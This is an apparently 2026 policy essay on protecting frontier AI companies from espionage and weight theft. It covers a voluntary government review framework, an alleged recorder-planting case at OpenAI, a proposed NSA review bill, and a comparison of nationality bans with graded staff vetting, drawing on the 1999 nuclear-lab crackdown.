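By August officials had finished the review framework that the June order called for, but the administration refused to publish it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details remained confidential. The most specific description comes from three unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, and whose account the conservative outlet The Blaze relayed in *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). They said the review was voluntary and exempted open-source models. Companies would host the models under review in secure environments, and their employees would have only limited use of them for the 30 days.

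If that is accurate, a measure meant to assess model safety also restricts researchers, including US citizens. Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. When he wrote on 13 October, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments.

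HSF Kramer also questioned how voluntary the review could be when the Commerce Department had the power to impose export controls overnight. In late June the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. The threat of export controls gives companies a reason to cooperate, but Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperation offers limited protection, since the company received the letter even though it had given the government an early look at its model.

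### The recorder at OpenAI

A case at OpenAI revived fears of spying in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September, employees found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives discussed research and product plans. The company called the FBI, which on 9 October arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked there since July 2025.

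The complaint, as described in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, alleges that the employee used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and the locations of executive meetings, and that someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse asked how to build and hide a recorder. The room where the first recorder was planted had no camera at the time, but OpenAI later added one, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. That day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

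Prosecutors charged the OpenAI employee with illegally intercepting conversations, not with espionage or the theft of trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings, according to the Associated Press article *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

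If the allegations are true, they fit Aschenbrenner's concern that algorithmic secrets can leak through conversation. They offer less support for controls based on nationality. Mint reported that the engineer is a permanent resident, so neither the deemed-export rule nor the 2025 ban at the weapons laboratories would have covered him.

### Calls for scrutiny and the hiring of former spies

After the arrest, Amy Kremer, chair of Humans First, which campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, called the situation at AI companies a national security threat. Her group said that foreign nationals working there could expose sensitive information. Kremer argued that a spy could learn a great deal without stealing a whole model, by finding out what a company was working on and with whom. She was right, but any employee with access could reveal the same information. The Google and OpenAI cases are not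 enough to show whether foreign staff are a greater risk than citizens, particularly since one of the cases has not come to trial.

A scandal at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, drew attention to a security risk that vetting foreign employees would not address. On 29 October The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to a former executive at one of the company's customers whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia denied that his dealings with her had involved sensitive information. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it.

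*Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how companies had already begun hiring people to look for spies. Most of the salaries ranged from $200,000 to about $500,000. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in June 2024, and after the recorder incident it was advertising for an investigator with counterintelligence skills. Anthropic added a former deputy director of the CIA and a former NSA cybersecurity director to the national security advisory council it set up in August 2025. No law requires these measures, and a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML estimated that 90% of companies still completely ignored the danger of a spy targeting an executive.

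### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill mainly concerns model safety, despite its name. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before releasing them, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. Reviewers would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

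The bill backed by Gottheimer would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could generally release its model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer said that outside testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The bill would make the June order's voluntary review mandatory. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would not require companies to vet their staff or protect their model weights.

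### What stood in December 2026

| Measure | Purpose | Legal force | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Keep controlled technology from foreign nationals | Binding on companies | In force |
| Executive order of 2 June | Model safety | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | In force, with no public text of the framework by mid-October |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Protection against theft and spying | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | In force, with no public figures on vetting help |
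| Commerce letter of 12 June | Model safety, through export controls | Binding on Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June |
| General bar on foreign staff using frontier models | Not stated publicly | Reported idea only | Not adopted |
| American AI Security Act | Model safety | Proposed | In two House committees |
| Feldman, Xiao and Dagher's eight measures | Security of AI companies | Proposed | Published on 30 November |

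Gottheimer's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. He would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters in the 2026 election said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were trying to add restrictions from four bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, the kind of law Congress used in 1999 and 2024 to restrict foreign scientists at the weapons laboratories.

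## How far the laboratory record applies to AI companies

People who write about security at AI companies often mention Los Alamos, but usually mean the secret town of the 1940s. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) uses the Manhattan Project to work out what a government effort to build advanced AI would require. *Charles McMillan Statement*, by a former director of Los Alamos, compares the early nuclear era with the government's task in overseeing AI.

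Nobody appears to have used the 1999 crackdown as a precedent for AI companies, so the comparison below is an untested inference from history. The 1999 crackdown is a better guide than the Manhattan Project to the harm a crackdown would do at AI companies. Manhattan Project scientists accepted secrecy when they joined, during a war, whereas in 1999 the government tightened the rules for people who already had careers, foreign colleagues and other job offers, as AI researchers do now.

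| | Weapons laboratories, 1999 | Frontier AI companies, 2026 | Likely cost of a crackdown at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Warhead codes, designs and test data | Model weights and research ideas | Lower for weights, higher for ideas |
| Legal basis for secrecy | Restricted Data and clearances | Contracts, trade-secret law and export controls | Higher |
| Ownership | Government sites run by contractors | Private companies | Higher if work stops, lower for well-designed rules |
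| Foreign researchers | In unclassified work only | Often in core research | Higher |
| Other jobs | Few for warhead designers | Many | Higher |
| Open work | Most research unclassified | Best methods already private | Lower for outside secrecy, higher for secrecy between colleagues |

### Weights and ideas

Wen Ho Lee needed nearly 40 hours to move about 806 megabytes of weapons files. A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, but AI Frontiers notes that anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. But companies can limit that access to very few people. Sella Nevo, who led an earlier RAND study on protecting weights, told the magazine that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full frontier model's weights.

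Nevo's study defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the best state spying organisations, which can have more than 1,000 staff. Even at that level, he said, only the small groups working directly on frontier models would have to accept extreme isolation. A crackdown limited to model weights should therefore disrupt less work than the 1999 rules, which covered whole laboratories where most research was unclassified.

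Research ideas are much harder to isolate. The Los Alamos physicists who studied lightning could discuss their science openly and move to a secure area to talk about weapons. An AI researcher with a better training method may not be able to separate the two, because the scientific result is also what the company needs to keep secret. Rules strict enough to stop such ideas from leaking would affect nearly every conversation at the company.

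AI companies also sell the use of their models to the public, which no laboratory does with its warhead codes. Nevo said that nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting sensitive information from an AI system connected to the internet. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, and OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models. Restrictions on employees would not stop either method.

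### Law and ownership

By 1999, everyone who worked on warheads had accepted a background investigation and the criminal penalties for mishandling Restricted Data. Most AI researchers have only signed employment contracts, so laboratory rules would be a much bigger change for them.

US law has no category that makes an AI method secret from the moment someone thinks of it. A government that wants to act quickly is therefore likely to use export controls, as the Commerce Department did in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Those controls treat people differently depending on their nationality. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, are stricter than the civilian export rules. Just Security reports that the government's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, and that a company cannot always predict which set of rules will apply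 to a model's answer.

Requiring every frontier AI researcher to hold a security clearance would bar all foreign nationals, including permanent residents, whom the 2025 laboratory ban exempts. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025).

A shutdown is more expensive for a private company than for a national laboratory. Los Alamos staff kept their salaries during the 2004 stand-down, and no competitor was trying to take the laboratory's customers. An AI company would have to pay idle researchers while its competitors kept working.

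On the other hand, a chief executive can order new controls on model weights without going through a federal department, its field offices and a contractor. Mitch and colleagues add that because so few companies build frontier models, overseers could adapt their approach to each one. But they warn that a company may neglect security if it believes its competitors are neglecting it too.

The work of the national laboratories and AI companies has begun to overlap. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave DOE $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models at its laboratories in partnership with industry. All three weapons laboratories have started work on using their data in AI systems. The 2025 nationality ban applies to company researchers who visit those laboratories.

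### Where the researchers come from

*Voices of Innovation*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The largest groups came from China (50 researchers), India (14), the United Kingdom (10) and Taiwan (9).

Many people born or educated abroad are US citizens, so the CSET figure is not the share of foreign nationals. Lee, a naturalized citizen from Taiwan, would have counted as foreign-born in a survey like CSET's, but not as a foreign national. The figure also covers leading researchers at both universities and companies, so it doesn't show the make-up of any one company's staff. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that about 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers were born abroad, but that figure covers a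 different group.

Other counts show how much American AI research depends on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference. According to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, 38% of the top researchers working in the United States in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, up from 27% in 2019, while 37% had taken theirs in the United States. Counting by first degree may understate China's contribution. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video generator Sora. He grew up in China but would count as American because he studied at Berkeley.

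The public evidence from the companies themselves is mostly anecdotal. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to the New York Times article *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

The work foreign researchers do matters more than their number. The 1999 moratorium excluded visitors who were not designing warheads, and the designers could continue their work without them. At an AI company, foreign researchers may be building the main product. Excluding them would disrupt the company's work far more, but they could also reveal more than the laboratories' visitors could.

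Top AI researchers could go elsewhere. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) found that the United States became a less attractive place for them to work between 2019 and 2022, while China, South Korea and Europe became more attractive. The pandemic may explain part of that. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), travel bans in early 2020 kept Chinese researchers out, and flights between the United States and China never recovered. Chinese engineers and researchers also told Carnegie that US customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew.

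CSET found that 87% of the leading foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers were still at American institutions in September 2022, several months after the China Initiative ended. This is some evidence against predictions of a mass departure, but these researchers had not been banned from doing their own jobs.

### Other jobs and open work

A warhead designer who disliked the new security rules in 1999 could do little but accept them or leave the field. Computer scientists had more options, and laboratory managers reported losing them to technology companies. Nearly all researchers at AI companies have similar options. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that if the government ordered top engineers to live in rural North Dakota, they would go to work for a startup.

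Even public statements can drive people away. According to The New York Times, the Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu wrote in October 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had called China a serious security threat. Feng Gai similarly left Los Alamos for the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Both employers lost a scientist, but the United States did not. If the government imposed the same restrictions on every frontier AI company, researchers could not avoid them by moving to a competitor, and more of those who left would probably go abroad or into other work.

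Secrecy towards outsiders should harm AI companies less than it harmed the laboratories, which attracted recruits partly by letting them publish. AI companies already keep their most valuable methods private, and people join them knowing that. Outside contacts still matter to the field as a whole. CSET found that half of the leading foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers collaborated internationally, compared with 38% of the others, and that both groups worked most often with colleagues from China.

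Secrecy between colleagues would be a greater change for AI companies than it was for the laboratories, which had used "need to know" for decades, even if they enforced it badly. An AI company that stopped its research teams from sharing their work might lose ideas that now come from people comparing results across projects.

### Reasons to reject the precedent

A supporter of a crackdown could accept all these differences and still argue that the laboratories' experience is no reason for restraint, because the stakes may be higher for AI companies. Even with full blueprints of the W88, China would have needed plutonium and factories to build one. A thief with a model's complete weights and enough computing power could run it almost at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, compares such a theft to Nazi Germany obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos.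 The supporter could conclude that preventing such a loss is worth some resignations and low morale.

The laboratories' history also gives little reason to trust voluntary reform. The Rudman panel found that officials had outlasted repeated attempts to change them, and other industries have had similar trouble. Mitch and colleagues describe how the Defense Department let its contractors certify their own computer security until audits in 2019 found that some had not set up multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The electricity industry's voluntary reliability standards worked poorly until Congress made them enforceable in 2005.

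The weapons programme survived, and most of the delays from the 2004 shutdown lasted about a year. Openness also had drawbacks. According to a private intelligence report cited by MeriTalk, 162 Chinese nationals who had worked at Los Alamos moved to Chinese universities and research institutes between 1987 and 2021.

The argument about stakes is strong, but it supports protecting weights rather than excluding foreigners in general. A measure's usefulness depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft. However valuable the weights are, barring a researcher who has no access to them does not reduce the chance that this person will copy them. There is also no public evidence that the 1999 moratorium prevented the theft of any secret.

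The failures of voluntary reform are a good reason to make security rules compulsory, but they do not show what the rules should require. The most durable improvement at Los Alamos was a technical change that moved secret data off removable disks.

The argument that the weapons programme survived is the least reassuring of the three. The laboratories had to maintain existing warheads, and nobody else could take over the work, whereas an AI company has to keep inventing and could lose its lead if it is delayed by a year. The count of 162 scientists does not show that any of them took secrets, and a ban would give more people a reason to make the same move.

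Despite these replies, a short halt to all access could be worth almost any disruption if officials had good evidence that someone was about to copy a model's weights. The stand-down of classified computing in April 1999, for example, lasted only two weeks. Such evidence would justify an emergency measure, but not a permanent rule about who may work at a company.

### Control plans and graded vetting

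The technology control plans that chip makers and defence contractors already use are an alternative to excluding foreign staff. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

An AI company would need to adapt the plan. In most industries, companies can tell who saw controlled information from a log of who opened which file. But employees at an AI company can get such information from an internal model without opening a file. Just Security therefore recommends recording employees' prompts to these models and the models' outputs.

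Screening can then depend on the harm that each person's access would allow:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also face questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest investigation, covering foreign influence and money problems, and continuous checks after that.

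The review of foreign contacts has a precedent in ITAR. One section permits certain transfers if an employer checks its staff for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with their agents, or business ties there. The check covers what people have done, and nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. Nationality would still matter in some jobs. Because of ITAR's policy on Chinese nationals, a company would probably have to keep them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model.

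The government could help with vetting. Mitch and colleagues suggest a partial background check that could, for example, look for links to foreign intelligence services. Because the check would not lead to a clearance, it could cover foreign nationals, but it would need new legal authority. More simply, companies could submit names to the government and receive a pass or a fail, as chemical plants once did to screen for terrorists. That programme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access.

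Government databases contain errors, so some innocent people would fail these checks. The agency that investigates people for clearances already had a large backlog in 2025. Checks for spying and terrorism may also miss an employee who is careless or needs money.

Some controls do not depend on judging character. The National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013. A similar rule for copying model weights would stop a lone insider of any nationality, if nobody could bypass it.

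### A company of 1,000 researchers

An example with invented numbers shows how a nationality ban differs from graded vetting. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign nationals. Thirty of the researchers can copy the model weights, and another 170 know important unreleased methods or test unreleased models. Foreign nationals make up 40% of both groups.

| Group (invented numbers) | US citizens | Foreign nationals | Under a nationality ban | Under graded vetting |
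|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can copy the weights | 18 | 12 | 12 lose access | All 30 face the closest investigation |
| Know key methods or test unreleased models | 102 | 68 | 68 lose access | All 170 face a review of foreign contacts |
| Everyone else | 480 | 320 | 320 lose access | All 800 face a basic check |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 lose access | Nobody loses access because of nationality alone |

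The ban removes 400 people, only 12 of whom could have copied the weights, and leaves 18 citizens who could. If exactly one of these 30 people is a spy, and each is equally likely to be, the ban has a 40% chance (12 in 30) of removing the spy. Vetting would have to catch a spy more than 40% of the time to do better.

The ban is more likely to remove a spy if foreign nationals are more likely to be spies. If each were three times as likely as a citizen, the chance that the ban removed the spy would rise to 36 in 54, or about 67%. Nobody knows the real ratio, or how often vetting catches spies. Even at that ratio, the company could protect its weights equally well by ending weight access for the 12 foreign nationals who have it, and all 400 could keep their jobs.

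Graded vetting is harder to justify for protecting research ideas. The ban would remove 80 of the 200 people in the top two groups, leaving 120 citizens who could still pass on what they know. Graded vetting would keep all 200 except anyone it found a problem with. It would also give only a basic check to the other 800, some of whom would overhear research ideas at lunch.

A ban and graded vetting would miss different insiders. A ban would miss someone like Lee, a citizen who was authorized to use the files he copied. Graded vetting would put a person with his access in the top group, where his unreported contacts and false statements should count against him. But DOE's security office recommended moving Lee off sensitive work in the 1980s, and he stayed, so vetting is useful only if managers act on the findings. Vetting would also miss a spy with a clean record, and might reveal too late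 that a foreign government had begun threatening a researcher's family.

Close investigation is also easier to justify for 30 people than for 1,000. If it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent people, the company would have to clear one or two researchers in the top group, compared with about 50 people if it investigated everyone as closely.

### Who would enforce the rules

A graded scheme still needs someone to make companies follow it. Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of American security rules, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They proposed four approaches for AI companies and rated each one:

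| Approach | Who would have to comply | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
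| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The first approach would need a new law. It would group developers into tiers by how much computing they used to train their models, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. Those in the top tier would have to show that they could resist attacks by foreign states, and government teams would try to break into their systems. All covered companies would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

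For the hardest requirements, the regulator would state the result it wanted and let the company choose the method, much as the Hamre Commission had recommended for DOE and its laboratories. A company that failed an inspection would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical one. The regulator would fine the company only if it missed the deadline, with fines starting at $10 million for the worst violations. This is nearly the opposite of Bill Richardson's "zero tolerance" policy, which made laboratory staff afraid to report mistakes.

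Government rules can still go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its computer-security guidance for chemical plants. Companies may also do only the minimum needed to pass an inspection, as laboratory scientists complained their own security staff did. An industry body would probably understand the technology better, but demanding standards would discourage companies from joining.

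The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies and had too little public data to tell which of the seven sets of rules had produced the best security.
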